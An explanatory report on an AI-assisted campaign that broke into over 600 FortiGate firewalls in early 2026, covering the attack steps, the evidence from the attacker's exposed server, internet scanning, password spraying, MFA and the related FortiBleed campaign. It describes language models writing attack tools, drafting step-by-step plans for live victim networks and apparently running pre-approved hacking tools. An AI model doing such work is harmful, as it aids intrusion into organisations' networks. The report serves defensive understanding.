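# How the AI-assisted FortiGate firewall campaign reported by Amazon in February 2026 worked

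## What Amazon reported and what the evidence is

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker or very small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, made by the American company Fortinet, in over 55 countries. The attacker found login pages open to the internet and got in with weak or reused passwords on devices that required only a password. The attacker then entered the networks behind the firewalls, took the complete password databases of several organisations and targeted their backup servers, a common step before a ransomware attack. Amazon made the campaign public on 20 February 2026. The campaign differed from many similar break-ins because the attacker, whose skill Amazon rated as low to medium, had used commercial AI services to write the tools and plan the intrusions.

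Most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from files the attacker left readable on the internet. The main account of these files is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a post by CJ Moses, chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, on the blog of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

### Firewalls and the networks behind them

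A firewall stands between two networks, usually an organisation's own network and the internet, and applies a list of rules to decide which traffic may pass. FortiGate firewalls come as physical boxes and as software, and they also inspect the traffic they let through. They often sit at the outer edge of a company's network and handle remote access for its staff, according to Xakep's *История FortiBleed. Как десятки тысяч устройств Fortinet стали фабрикой для сбора данных* (2026).

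That remote access runs over an SSL-VPN, a service on the firewall that gives a logged-in user an encrypted connection into the internal network. Someone working from home can log in and reach file servers and internal websites much as they would from the office. Administrators configure the firewall through a separate login page or service called the management interface. They can also export all of the firewall's settings, including accounts, stored secrets, rules and routes, as a configuration file. This is an ordinary backup that lets an administrator rebuild a broken device quickly.

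Most sizeable organisations run a Windows network behind the firewall and manage it with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for accounts and permissions. Active Directory runs on servers called domain controllers, which hold the password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords) of every account in the network. An intruder who gets administrator rights over a domain controller can therefore usually reach almost anything else on the network.

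Staff traffic and internal services pass through the firewall, as Xakep points out, and an intruder with administrative access can change its settings and create new accounts. The configuration file is even more valuable. According to AWS, a FortiGate's file contains SSL-VPN users' credentials with recoverable passwords, administrators' credentials, the layout and routing of the internal network, and firewall rules that reveal how the organisation has arranged its systems. A single successful login to the management interface can therefore give an intruder the network's layout and the credentials to come back through the SSL-VPN as an apparently legitimate user. A defender then has to notice that someone else is using an employee's account.

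CyberInsider lists managed service providers, telecom companies and industrial firms among the typical owners of FortiGates. A managed service provider runs other companies' networks, so an attacker with access to its equipment may also have access to its clients.

### Amazon's account of the campaign

The compromised devices were widely spread, with concentrations in South Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, West Africa, Northern Europe and Southeast Asia. Amazon found no preference for any industry and inferred that the attacker was opportunistic, choosing victims because they were easy to enter. Some devices were clustered on neighbouring internet addresses or used the same unusual port number for the management interface. Amazon's analysts took this as a sign that each cluster belonged to a single large organisation or managed service provider. The number of organisations that lost control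 of a firewall is therefore probably below 600, but Amazon gives no figure for it.

In outline, the attacker:

1. scanned the internet for FortiGate management interfaces;
2. tried commonly reused passwords on them;
3. exported the configuration file of each device that let the login through, and recovered the credentials stored in it;
4. used those credentials to connect to the internal network over the VPN;
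5. mapped that network with a custom tool and picked out the domain controllers;
6. attacked Active Directory, copied its password hashes and used them to move to other machines;
7. tried to get into the servers that ran Veeam, a widely used backup product.

The campaign did not reach the last step in most places. Amazon describes the attacks on backups as consistent with preparation for ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files for extortion, but reports no case in which the attacker deployed it.

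Moses's post gives stronger evidence for how the attacker worked than for who the attacker was. The attacker's language is the best-supported part of the identification because it is inferred from a large body of working documents in Russian, but it does not establish nationality. The evidence for the motive is weaker. The post opens by calling the attacker financially motivated, but the formal assessment further down calls this motive "suspected", based on the indiscriminate choice of victims and the attacker's low sophistication. Amazon cites no ransom note, payment or offer to sell access. The attacker's interest in backup servers suggests extortion, and a criminal motive is the most likely explanation, but it is inferred from behaviour.

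Amazon attributed the campaign to an individual or small group, which Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) paraphrased as a small group "or possibly just one person". Moses adds that the attacker has no known tie to any state-sponsored hacking group. Amazon assessed that the attacker could run standard tools and automate routine work but could not fix a failed attack, and tended to leave well-defended networks alone.

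Amazon said that AWS infrastructure "was not observed to be involved", which is a claim about what its analysts saw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* and CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* both dropped that qualification and stated that AWS infrastructure was not involved. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but Amazon has an obvious interest in the answer as a large cloud company, and its original wording is more careful.

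### The exposed server

Amazon's analysts came across the attacker's publicly accessible infrastructure during routine work. It hosted malicious tools, and the attacker had also stored AI-generated attack plans, victims' configuration files and the source code of custom programs there, all unencrypted. AWS rated the attacker's own security as inadequate, and outsiders can describe the campaign in such detail because of that lapse.

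On 21 February, one day after Amazon's post, the security blog Cyber and Ramen published *LLMs in the Kill Chain*, an analysis of an exposed server holding more than 1,400 files. According to CyberInsider, the files included stolen FortiGate configurations, Active Directory data, credential dumps, exploit code and AI-generated attack plans, and documented, among other things, an intrusion at an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region. Summaries of the analysis agree that it came from Cyber and Ramen, but not on who wrote it. CyberInsider credits an independent Japanese researcher but later refers to "the Hunt.io investigation" (Hunt.io is a company whose platform catalogues open directories on the internet). *Hackers Leverage DeepSeek and Claude to Attack FortiGate Devices Worldwide*, published by Cyber Security News, refers to Cyber and Ramen "analysts".

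Amazon and Cyber and Ramen very probably looked at the same operation, though not necessarily the same machine. CyberInsider says that it appears to be the same campaign, and two security vendors, Aviatrix and Ampcus Cyber, in *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide*, list both posts as sources on one set of attacks. Both posts also describe FortiGate configurations, custom tools in Go and Python, the same open-source scanners, an interest in Veeam, and more than one commercial language model. Some of that agreement may come from the retelling, however. Assured (2026) describes the steps of the scanning program that Cyber and Ramen found in almost the same words that Amazon used for its reconnaissance tool. A writer who already believes that two reports concern one campaign will naturally merge them, which makes the match look closer than it was in the originals. Amazon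 does not mention the blog and gives no count of files.

Team Cymru provided a check that does not depend on the attacker's files. The company collects NetFlow, the summary records that network equipment keeps of which internet address contacted which other address. Amazon had published two addresses that the attacker used, and Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports traffic between FortiGate devices and the address used for scanning. This confirms that the address was active and that FortiGates were among its targets, but it cannot confirm any break-ins, because flow records of failed and successful logins look much alike. Team Cymru's data also place the address with a hosting network in Switzerland, which is consistent with Amazon's statement about its own infrastructure.

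The same lookup found a program that Amazon had not mentioned, CyberStrikeAI, running at the attacker's address. It is an open-source platform, by a developer in China, that connects more than 100 security tools to AI models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker had used it "to execute the attacks", but Team Cymru's evidence shows only that the program was running on the attacker's machine. It was last seen there on 30 January, nineteen days before the campaign ended by Amazon's dating. The evidence is a banner on a port, which doesn't show which firewalls, if any, the attacker used the program against.

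### What the AI services did

Amazon's analysts found that the attacker had used language models from at least two commercial providers, which they did not name. The attacker relied mainly on one for programming, planning and other help, and turned to the other for extra plans when stuck inside a particular network. In one instance, the attacker pasted in the complete internal layout of a live victim's network, including addresses, machine names and working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach further systems. The plans the models produced included estimates of time and the chance of success. The attacker also had AI write many scripts, including ones to parse configuration files, open VPN connections, run scans and collect the results. AWS recognised machine-written code partly because its comments merely repeated function names and more effort had gone into formatting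 the output than into making the program work. This style alone would be weak evidence of AI use, since inexperienced human programmers also write this way, but the saved plans are much stronger evidence.

Cyber and Ramen identified the models as DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name, and Claude, from the American company Anthropic. It also named two custom components, CHECKER2 and ARXON. CHECKER2 opened VPN connections and scanned the networks behind them, many at a time. ARXON passed the scan results to the language models and returned their analysis as attack plans, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting a language model to outside data and tools. The summaries differ slightly on what each model did. Cyber Security News reports that DeepSeek drew up the plans while Claude assessed vulnerabilities and ran the attack tools, whereas CyberInsider reports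 that both models contributed to the plans. CyberInsider also reports folders named after Claude and a settings file that pre-approved a list of hacking tools, so that the model could run them without asking each time. This would mean that the AI helped carry out some of the intrusions as well as advising on them, though the settings file does not show how often the model used that permission.

Moses's central claim is that, without AI, an operation of this scale would have needed a significantly larger and more skilled team. Amazon bases this on the volume and variety of the custom software, and does not compare the campaign with an earlier one. The argument is fairly convincing for the software, because someone who could not debug a failed exploit would have had trouble writing it alone. It is less convincing for breaking into the 600 firewalls, because trying common passwords on a login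 page takes very little code, and attackers were automating it long before language models existed. If AI made a large difference, it was probably after the login, when somebody had to read hundreds of configuration files and decide what to do with each network.

### Devices, targets and countries

The two sets of figures reported for the campaign measure different things, though writers sometimes treat them as competing estimates. Amazon reported more than 600 compromised devices in more than 55 countries, but did not explain in its post how the analysts arrived at the count. Cyber and Ramen reported 2,516 targets in 106 countries, based on a log that the attacker's software wrote while working through a list. Assured calls these "potential targets", and Cyber Security News says the software "processed" them, but neither description means that the targets were breached.

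The log's 2,516 entries may not all represent compromised firewalls. According to CyberInsider, the work on each target started from a FortiGate configuration, which suggests that the attacker had already been inside the device. That would put the number of compromised firewalls at about 2,500, four times Amazon's figure, but the attacker could have obtained the configurations another way. In January 2025, a group calling itself Belsen Group publicly released configuration data from about 15,000 FortiGates for free. Partridge examined the leak and found the data genuine but dating from 2022. No public evidence shows that this attacker downloaded it, and the gap could also come from duplicate entries, repeated runs or a stricter standard of proof at Amazon. It is safer to use 600 as the number of compromised devices and to treat 2,516 as the length of a work list. Dividing 600 by 2,516 to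 get a success rate of about a quarter would be a mistake, because it is unknown whether Amazon's 600 devices are even on the list.

By Amazon's dates, 600 devices over the 39 days from 11 January to 18 February is an average of just over 15 a day, or about one every hour and a half. Mass scanning tends to produce its successes in bursts, so the daily number probably varied. The start date is also uncertain, because 11 January is when the attacker's two addresses first appear in Amazon's records. Ampcus Cyber mentions an earlier phase in December 2025, in which the attacker used a different open-source framework called HexStrike. If some of the 600 logins belong to that phase, the average pace was slower.

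The pace of 15 a day applies only to firewalls. Amazon says only that the deeper intrusions, which reached Active Directory, affected "multiple organizations". Ampcus Cyber lists confirmed compromises at a telecom company in Turkey and a media company in Asia, besides the industrial gas company.

In October, Greig (2026) reported a far larger number of compromised FortiGates, more than 86,000 in 194 countries, in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*. FortiBleed also relied on reused or leaked passwords and was also discovered because the attackers left a server open. As far as public reporting shows, it is a separate campaign, so its totals don't belong with those of the campaign Amazon reported.

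### What an attacker's server can prove

Some files on an attacker's server are much stronger evidence than others. A configuration file from a named organisation's firewall is strong evidence that somebody extracted it from that firewall at some time. A full set of an organisation's password hashes is stronger still, because it normally comes from a domain controller. A log line records that a program ran and the result it reported. An attack plan proves only intent, which is especially important here because a language model can produce a detailed, confidently worded plan for a network that nobody has entered.

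Moses's post makes these distinctions, but they are easy to miss. It says that the attacker's documentation describes the "intended use" of a tool against domain controllers, and separately that "in confirmed compromises" the attacker obtained complete credential databases. It does not say how Amazon confirmed those compromises. The post's summary attributes the finding about Active Directory to "our analysis of public sources", presumably the openly readable files and perhaps the Cyber and Ramen material. That wording does not suggest that Amazon's staff examined the victims' own systems.

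Researchers found several other attackers' servers in 2026, and these give some idea of how much a list of targets can overstate the damage. One belonged to a crew that broke into websites in bulk. Its target lists named more than 1.4 million domains, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Hacker Server Reveals WP-SHELLSTORM Backdooring Thousands of WordPress Sites* (2026). One team that studied the server counted 25,195 sites with evidence of compromise, and another, which counted only backdoors that were still active, found a little over 5,700. The crew tried one of its exploits on more than 560,000 sites and succeeded on 77. Early reports on FortiBleed gave a figure of 21,632 affected domains, while OffSeq's *Inside the FortiBleed Open Directory* reports signs of intrusion into the internal network at 918 organisations.

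The security company Group-IB was even more cautious about a server it found in July 2026, which belonged to a different Russian-speaking attacker who targeted FortiGates. Its researchers saved 35 of 457 files before the directory went offline. According to IntelFusions' *Exposed server spills hacker's 14 months of attacks* (2026), Group-IB warned that many of its findings rest on recorded commands, with no independent proof that the break-ins succeeded.

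Amazon's figure of 600 is more informative than a target list, because Amazon presents it as a count of devices the attacker got into. There is much less evidence of what happened beyond the firewalls. An attacker's server holds only what the attacker chose to save, so the victims' logs would be needed to tell whether an administrator noticed the login, how long the intruder stayed and what left the network. The files also don't cover what happened to victims after 18 February. An organisation whose passwords the attacker had already copied could still lose its data weeks later, to this attacker or to anyone who had bought or found the same files.

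## Management interfaces open to the internet

A management interface is exposed when it accepts login attempts from any internet address, so anyone who finds it can try passwords. AWS reports that the attacker got in through exposed interfaces. According to TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* (2026), the victims appeared to have only an internet-accessible FortiGate in common.

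Many FortiGates also expose an SSL-VPN login page to the internet. That page has to be open because employees connect from homes, hotels and phones whose addresses can't be listed in advance. Administrators are few and usually work from a small number of known places, so their login page can be closed to everyone else. A stolen administrator password is also more useful to an attacker than a VPN user's, because it gives control of the firewall itself.

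An organisation can restrict the management interface with "trusted hosts", a list of addresses from which an administrator may log in. Fortinet's support site explains that the firewall drops a login from any other address, even if the password is correct. Each list applies to only one account, however, so an organisation that leaves one administrator unrestricted is still open to password guessing against that account. AWS also recommends a bastion host, a well-guarded server that administrators must log in to first, or a management network separate from ordinary traffic.

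### Why administrators leave the page open

Fortinet has long advised customers to avoid administration from the internet unless their configuration requires it (*Management access*, an older help page). The login page's default address is 192.168.1.99, a private address that is unreachable from the internet. An exposed page therefore usually means that somebody turned on outside access, and there are ordinary reasons for doing so.

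A branch office or shop may have a firewall but no technician. If an administrator can reach that firewall only through the site's VPN connection to head office, they have to travel there when the connection fails. A login page open to the internet lets them avoid the trip. Managed service providers have the same problem at every client.

A list of trusted hosts would make remote access safer, but it needs some upkeep. According to Fortinet, the list has to include the public address of the administrator's connection, and many home and mobile connections change that address from time to time. An administrator who was once locked out during an emergency may prefer to leave the list empty, which is the default and allows logins from anywhere. Other management pages are probably open because an installer needed access for a day and never turned it off.

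### The four ports

Amazon's analysts concluded from the attacker's tools that the attacker had scanned systematically for management interfaces on ports 443, 8443, 10443 and 4443. A port is a number that identifies one service on a machine, so one internet address can offer a website on one port and a mail server on another.

A FortiGate's login page uses port 443, the standard port for encrypted web pages, unless someone changes the setting. Administrators often have to change it because another service needs 443, for example when the firewall forwards traffic on that port to a web server behind it. Since version 7.6.1 of the firewall's operating system, IPsec, a type of VPN, also uses 443 by default and takes precedence over the login page on the same connection, according to Fortinet's *Configuring ports*.

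People who move the login page to a new port tend to pick a number they can remember. The other three ports on the attacker's list are easy to remember because they all end in 443, and Fortinet uses 10443 in its example of moving the page. By checking these four ports, the attacker could expect to find a large share of exposed login pages.

### How long a scan takes

An address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two numbering systems, is a 32-bit number, so about 4.29 billion are possible. Registries had allocated 3.687 billion of them by the end of 2025, according to APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026), and networks were using about 3 billion on the public internet. Searching all of them used to take weeks or many machines. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) presented a free scanner that could check one port on every public IPv4 address in about 44 minutes, from one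 ordinary server with a gigabit connection.

ZMap sends each address one small packet, the same kind that opens a normal connection. Most addresses do not reply. A machine with the port open sends back an acceptance, and one with the port closed normally sends back a refusal. ZMap puts a check value, computed from the destination address, into each probe. A genuine reply contains a matching value, so ZMap can recognise it without keeping a record of every probe and waiting for the answer, as older scanners did.

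The program can also choose addresses without keeping a list of those it has already tried. It treats the current address as a number, multiplies it by a fixed number, and takes the remainder after division by the prime 2³² + 15 to get the next one. With a suitable multiplier, this sequence covers every possible address once before repeating, in an order that looks random. The scan reaches neighbouring addresses at widely separated times, so it does not flood any single network.

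In the 2013 tests, ZMap sent up to 1.4 million packets a second. For today's number of allocated addresses, the sum is:

3,687,000,000 addresses ÷ 1,400,000 per second ≈ 2,630 seconds ≈ 44 minutes

Four ports therefore take just under three hours. With a slower network card, Durumeric and colleagues estimated an hour and ten minutes per port, or four hours and forty minutes for all four. An attacker with a hundredth of ZMap's top speed would need about twelve days, still well within the campaign's 39 days. Newer tools are much faster. *XMap* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports covering the whole 32-bit space in under five minutes on a ten-gigabit connection, so four ports would take less than 20 minutes.

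Many machines other than FortiGates answer on port 443, so the attacker's software has to request a page from each machine that replies and check whether it looks like a FortiGate's. This takes longer than the scan. In 2013, Durumeric and colleagues needed just under ten hours to scan port 443 and collect the security certificates of the servers behind it, when about 34.5 million machines had that port open. A complete search of four ports today might take one machine a few days, but it would still be cheap and easy to repeat. A single pass misses about 2.7% of web servers, according to *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024), so no owner can rely on being missed.

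These figures show that one person could have searched the whole internet, but Amazon does not say this attacker did. The attacker may have scanned only part of it, or used somebody else's results. Search engines such as Shodan scan the internet continuously and let users look up devices by type. The FortiBleed attackers used Shodan as well as their own scanner, according to The Hacker News (2026).

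### Whether hiding the page helps

Keeping a firewall's address secret gives it essentially no protection. Durumeric and colleagues tested this in 2013 on Tor bridges, entry points to the Tor anonymity network whose addresses the Tor Project keeps off public lists. They scanned just two ports across the internet and found between 79% and 86% of the bridges.

Moving the login page to an unusual port helps a little more. Fortinet's *Port selection for administrative access* describes this as best practice, and it would have hidden the page from a scan of these four ports, unless the administrator chose 10443 or another of the four. Checking every port on every address at ZMap's 2013 speed would take about five and a half years.

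An attacker rarely needs to do that, however. If a FortiGate's SSL-VPN portal answers on port 443, the attacker knows that the address belongs to a FortiGate and can check all its other ports in about a minute, at a thousand packets a second. Only about 6% of services using TLS, the web's standard encryption, run on port 443, as Durumeric and colleagues noted in 2024, so the developers of the scanner ZMap have added support for scanning many ports at once. Fewer people will find a login page on an unusual port, but anyone who does can still attempt a login unless the firewall has a complete list of trusted hosts.

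### How many FortiGates are exposed

Published figures for exposed Fortinet devices range from about 10,000 to more than three million, mainly because the sources count different things. The sources also rarely count management interfaces separately from SSL-VPN portals.

The largest count comes from Censys, a company that scans the internet and sells access to the results. Its *January 29 Advisory* (2026), published during the campaign, gives 3,280,081 exposed "web properties". A web property is a service at a particular port or host name, and one device can have many, so the number of devices is far smaller.

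Criminal IP's *FortiBleed Campaign Analysis* (2026) reports that a search on 18 June 2026 returned 173,367 results with "FortiGate" in the page title. The company, which runs a similar search engine, warns that this total includes both management pages and SSL-VPN portals and may count the same device more than once. The search also misses FortiGates whose pages have a different title, which may partly explain why SOCRadar's *Dismantling FortiBleed* (2026) reports that the FortiBleed campaign targeted more than 430,000 FortiGates.

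The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet and warns the owners of vulnerable devices, publishes narrower counts. Each covers only devices with a particular flaw or setting, but some of them say more about management interfaces than the large totals do:

- **January 2025:** more than 48,000 internet-facing FortiGates lacked the patch for a flaw that attackers were using against exposed management interfaces, according to Help Net Security's *48,000+ internet-facing Fortinet firewalls still open to attack*.
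- **December 2025:** at least 25,000 addresses had Fortinet devices with FortiCloud single sign-on enabled, a feature that lets administrators log in with a Fortinet cloud account. IBTimes UK's *FortiCloud SSO Exposure* (2025) adds that Yutaka Sejiyama, a researcher at the company Macnica, found more than 30,000.
- **January 2026:** the number with that feature exposed was down to about 11,000, according to The National CIO Review's *Nearly 11,000 Fortinet Firewalls at Risk as SSO Exploit Escalates*. Attackers were abusing the feature at the time, so many owners may have switched it off and left the login page open.

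The flaw and the sign-on feature both concern the management interface, so most of the devices in these counts probably had a management page that anyone on the internet could reach. This suggests that at least tens of thousands of interfaces were exposed. If there were 50,000 when the campaign began, the attacker got into a little over 1% of them.

The attacker therefore did not compromise most exposed firewalls, even though exposure was common among the victims. Exposure was also common in FortiBleed, where the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found the management interface open to the internet on most of the affected devices, according to Help Net Security's *74,000 Fortinet firewall credentials exposed in FortiBleed data leak*. An open interface let the attacker try passwords, but whether any of them worked depended on the login settings.

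### Did the attacker choose the victims?

Amazon described the campaign as opportunistic, meaning the attacker broke into whichever organisations were easy to enter rather than targeting particular ones. If that is right, the victims should be a cross-section of organisations with exposed firewalls and weak logins.

The three confirmed victims that Ampcus Cyber lists are in industries with little in common, which is consistent with Amazon's statement that it saw no preference for any sector. Three is a very small sample, but Amazon's statement is based on a much larger group.

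The regions where Amazon found the campaign concentrated only partly match those with many exposed FortiGates. Amazon lists South Asia and Southeast Asia, and Asia does have many exposed devices. It had 20,687 of the roughly 50,000 unpatched devices in Shadowserver's count of January 2025, according to UZCERT's *Over 50,000 Fortinet Devices at Risk* (2025). A year later it had 5,355 of the more than 10,000 firewalls that still lacked a patch for a flaw from 2020, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 10,000 Fortinet Firewalls Worldwide Still Vulnerable to 2FA Bypass Attacks* (2026). But North America, which Amazon does not list, came second in that later count, and the United States alone had more than 5,400 of the 25,000 addresses with FortiCloud sign-on.

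North American firewalls may have had better passwords or used a second factor more often, which would be consistent with opportunistic targeting. The attacker may also have avoided the United States, which would suggest the targeting wasn't purely opportunistic. Or there may be no real gap, since Amazon's list ends with "among other regions" and gives no numbers. Comparing the number of victims in each country with the number of exposed devices there would help settle the question.

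The attacker may also have broken into firewalls opportunistically and then chosen more selectively which networks to pursue. CyberInsider reports that the language models helped prioritise targets using scans of the internal networks, and Amazon saw the attacker leave difficult networks alone. The attacker may have found the industrial gas company by chance and then pursued it deliberately.

The most interesting evidence that the attacker chose targets deliberately is the clusters of firewalls with neighbouring addresses or a shared unusual port. Internet providers usually assign addresses in blocks, so neighbouring addresses often belong to one customer, and a shared unusual port suggests that the same team set up the devices. An attacker who recognised a service provider and went after the rest of its firewalls would produce clusters like these.

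Clusters of compromised firewalls could appear even if the attacker did not recognise that the devices were related. If a provider's technicians set up 40 firewalls from one template, all 40 may have the same exposed management page, port and weak password, and an automated search would eventually get into every one. Shared settings are the likelier explanation for the clusters because they require nothing beyond what the attacker's tools already did. The attacker may also have taken a password from one firewall's configuration file and tried it on neighbouring firewalls.

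The port numbers could help tell these apart. If the firewalls in a cluster shared port 8443 or 10443, the attacker's ordinary scan would have found them. If they shared a port outside the four the attacker scanned, the attacker must have searched for it separately or got it from another source, such as a search engine or a stolen configuration file. The login times would also help, since a burst of logins to one provider's firewalls soon after the first success would suggest a deliberate sweep. Amazon's post gives neither the clusters' port numbers nor the login times.

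## Weak and reused passwords without a second factor

An attacker who finds an open login page still needs a valid username and password. The firewalls in Amazon's report used single-factor authentication, so these were enough to log in.

### Four kinds of credential attack

A credential attack is any attempt to break into a system by logging in. The main kinds differ in where the passwords come from and how the attacker spreads the attempts, and a defence that stops one kind may not work against another.

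- **Default passwords:** the attacker tries the login that a manufacturer or installer puts on every new device. This works if the owner never changed it.
- **Brute force:** the attacker makes a long series of guesses at one account. In the strict sense, a program tries every possible combination. A dictionary attack, the more practical version, works through a list of likely passwords.
- **Password spraying:** the attacker tries one or a few common passwords on a very large number of accounts or devices. Each account records only a few failures, so it rarely locks.
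- **Credential stuffing:** the attacker tries username and password pairs stolen from one service on other services, and relies on people having reused them. The definition comes from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Credential Compromise of FortiGate Devices ("FortiBleed")* (2026).

Trying every possible password over the internet is close to hopeless against a random one. If a firewall blocks logins for a minute after three wrong guesses, an attacker can make 4,320 guesses a day. At that rate, trying all of the roughly 209 billion combinations of eight lower-case letters would take more than 130,000 years, but trying the hundred most common passwords would take about half an hour.

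### Which kind Amazon's attacker used

According to Amazon, the attacker's tools tried "commonly reused credentials". This could mean passwords that many people choose, which would make the attack password spraying, or passwords that one person has used in several places, which would make it credential stuffing. Spraying seems more likely, because Amazon also calls the credentials weak and tells owners to change "default and common credentials". The attacker probably tried a fairly short list of common logins, including some defaults, on a very large number of firewalls.

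Journalists often use "brute force" for any automated password guessing. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Major Hack Campaign Against Fortinet Devices Compromised Prominent Organizations* (2026), describes it as guessing passwords repeatedly. ITPro's *Passwords nicked for nearly 74,000 Fortinet devices* applies the term to FortiBleed, whose attackers also used leaked passwords. The campaign Amazon reported also fits this loose sense. There is no good evidence that it used brute force in the strict sense, because Amazon does not describe long runs of guesses at single accounts.

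Amazon does not say how many attempts the attacker made, which usernames they tried or where the passwords came from. The attacker could have taken the passwords from a public list of common ones, bought them or got them from an older leak, such as the FortiGate data that Belsen Group released in 2025.

Whether the attacker guessed the passwords or took them from a leaked list matters to firewall owners, because a long, unique password protects against spraying but not against stuffing if it has leaked and nobody has changed it since. Logs from firewalls that kept the attacker out could help show which method was used. Failed logins under generic names such as "admin" would suggest spraying, while attempts under the names of a company's own staff would suggest a leaked list.

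### Why a tiny success rate is enough

If an attacker can reach N devices, and each has a probability p of accepting one of the attacker's passwords, the expected number of break-ins is N × p. Amazon does not give N, so any success rate for its campaign has to borrow a figure from elsewhere. The FortiBleed attackers tried passwords on about 320,000 FortiGates, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *'FortiBleed' leak exposes credentials for nearly 74,000 firewalls*. With that number as an illustration:

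600 ÷ 320,000 ≈ 0.0019, or about 0.19%

That is one firewall in 533. The true rate could easily be several times higher, as in the earlier estimate of just over 1% of 50,000 exposed interfaces. In either case, the attacker would have entered 600 firewalls despite failing to get into about 99% of them.

Guessing passwords at this scale takes little time. Ten guesses at each of 320,000 firewalls is 3.2 million attempts, which a program making ten a second would finish in under four days. The success rate also depends on the length of the password list, although each extra password adds less than the one before if the attacker starts with the most common.

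The expected number of compromised firewalls is the same whether or not they resemble one another, but the losses are distributed very differently among owners. Suppose a service provider has 40 firewalls and attackers have a 0.19% chance of getting into each one. If each firewall has an independently chosen password, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0019)⁴⁰, or about 7%. If all 40 share one password, the chance is only 0.19%, but the provider would lose all of them at once, as may have happened in the clusters that Amazon found.

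### What a second factor would have stopped

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware device, so a guessed password isn't enough to log in. On the firewalls in the campaign Amazon reported, MFA would have stopped the first login even where the password was weak. If the owner had also required it for the VPN, the VPN passwords stored in the configuration files would have been much less useful to the attacker. AWS recommends MFA for both firewall administration and VPN access.

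Fortinet told ITPro that organisations that regularly change passwords and use MFA face "minimal risk" from the stolen FortiBleed credentials. That is reasonable if an attacker has only a password and has not yet entered the firewall, but too reassuring if the attacker is already inside. MFA also has some other gaps.

The most common gap is probably an account that the MFA requirement doesn't cover. A company may ask employees for a code on the VPN but exempt its administrators, an old test account or an account that a program uses to log in automatically, and an attacker needs only one of these. Intruders can also create their own accounts. The FortiBleed attackers added administrators on thousands of devices under names such as "forticloud-sync" and "support_fortinet", according to Help Net Security's *What the Fortibleed campaign means for organizations running FortiGate firewalls* (2026).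 If the owner later turns on MFA for the original administrators, the intruder's account still works with a password alone. Kevin Beaumont therefore advised owners who could not rebuild an affected device to delete every administrator account and create new ones with MFA.

MFA also doesn't stop an attacker from using a software flaw to skip the login, and it can't protect secrets the attacker steals after someone else logs in. SC Media reports that the FortiBleed attackers captured session cookies and used them to open companies' web applications. A session cookie is the token a website gives a browser after a successful login, and anyone who holds a valid one can usually skip both the password and the code. Many systems inside a company network don't require a second factor.

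Some second factors are weaker than others because a fake login page can collect a code and pass it to the real page within seconds. The FBI and the US Secret Service therefore recommend "phishing-resistant" MFA, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *FBI and Secret Service Warn of FortiBleed Lockout Threat*. One example is a hardware key that responds only to the genuine site. Amazon does not describe any phishing in the campaign it reported, so an ordinary code would probably have been enough to protect accounts whose passwords were guessed.

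### FortiBleed, a larger campaign with the same method

The FortiBleed campaign used the same approach with more people, more passwords and more time. It became public in mid-June 2026, after the security researcher Volodymyr "Bob" Diachenko found the attackers' files on an open server. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned Fortinet's customers on 18 June, and the FBI and Secret Service issued a joint advisory on 6 October because the campaign was still going on.

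According to SOCRadar, the attackers kept two collections of passwords. One was a general list of usernames and passwords, probably assembled from old leaks and purchased data, which they used against several kinds of product. The other was a set of 16 dictionaries written specifically for FortiGate administrator accounts. FortiBleed therefore combined credential stuffing with dictionary attacks, and the FBI and Secret Service report that it also used password spraying.

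The process ran roughly as follows:

1. The attackers scanned for open ports and discarded every machine that was not a FortiGate.
2. A program paired each remaining firewall with each login on a list.
3. A second program tried the pairs on the administrators' page and the SSL-VPN page. Another tried the dictionaries on SSH, a text-based service for remote administration.
4. On firewalls that let them in, the attackers used a built-in diagnostic feature to record login traffic from the network behind.
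5. They extracted passwords and hashes from the recordings, cracked the hashes on rented graphics processors and tried the results on further systems.

Diachenko put the number of attempts on FortiGates at about 1.16 billion, according to Root.cz's *FortiBleed* (2026), an average of about 3,600 for each of the 320,000 targets. SOCRadar saw the checking program run up to 25,000 attempts in parallel. At that rate, if each attempt took one second, the program could have made all 1.16 billion in about 13 hours.

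The attackers made so many guesses that they cluttered their own recordings of login traffic, so they wrote programs to remove the guesses. They also discarded any device that accepted more than three different logins, because it was probably a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to watch attackers.

### How many firewalls FortiBleed compromised

Published counts run from about 74,000 to 86,644, and some figures are much higher. They measure different things:

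| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 73,932 | Hudson Rock, a cybercrime research company | Firewall web addresses with stolen logins |
| About 75,000 | Kevin Beaumont | Affected devices |
| 86,644 | SOCRadar | Devices with logins that the attackers had verified |
| 237,330 | SOCRadar | Working SSH logins in one of the attackers' files |
| About 320,000 | Volodymyr Diachenko | FortiGates on which the attackers tried passwords |
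| More than 430,000 | SOCRadar | FortiGates that the attackers targeted |

There is good evidence that many of the logins were genuine. Help Net Security reports that Beaumont worked with several of the listed organisations and confirmed that their usernames and passwords were real. The FBI and Secret Service repeated the figure of 86,644 in October, but they cited SOCRadar, so they add little independent support for it. SOCRadar had started at 30,791 and raised the number as it found more data. The total may also be incomplete, since Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2026), a special report dated 26 June, covers a further set of compromised devices that the security company SpyCloud found on the attackers' infrastructure.

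The 237,330 SSH logins probably belong to a smaller number of firewalls. One device can have several accounts, and the sniffing program on the machines SOCRadar observed had loaded only 6,127 devices.

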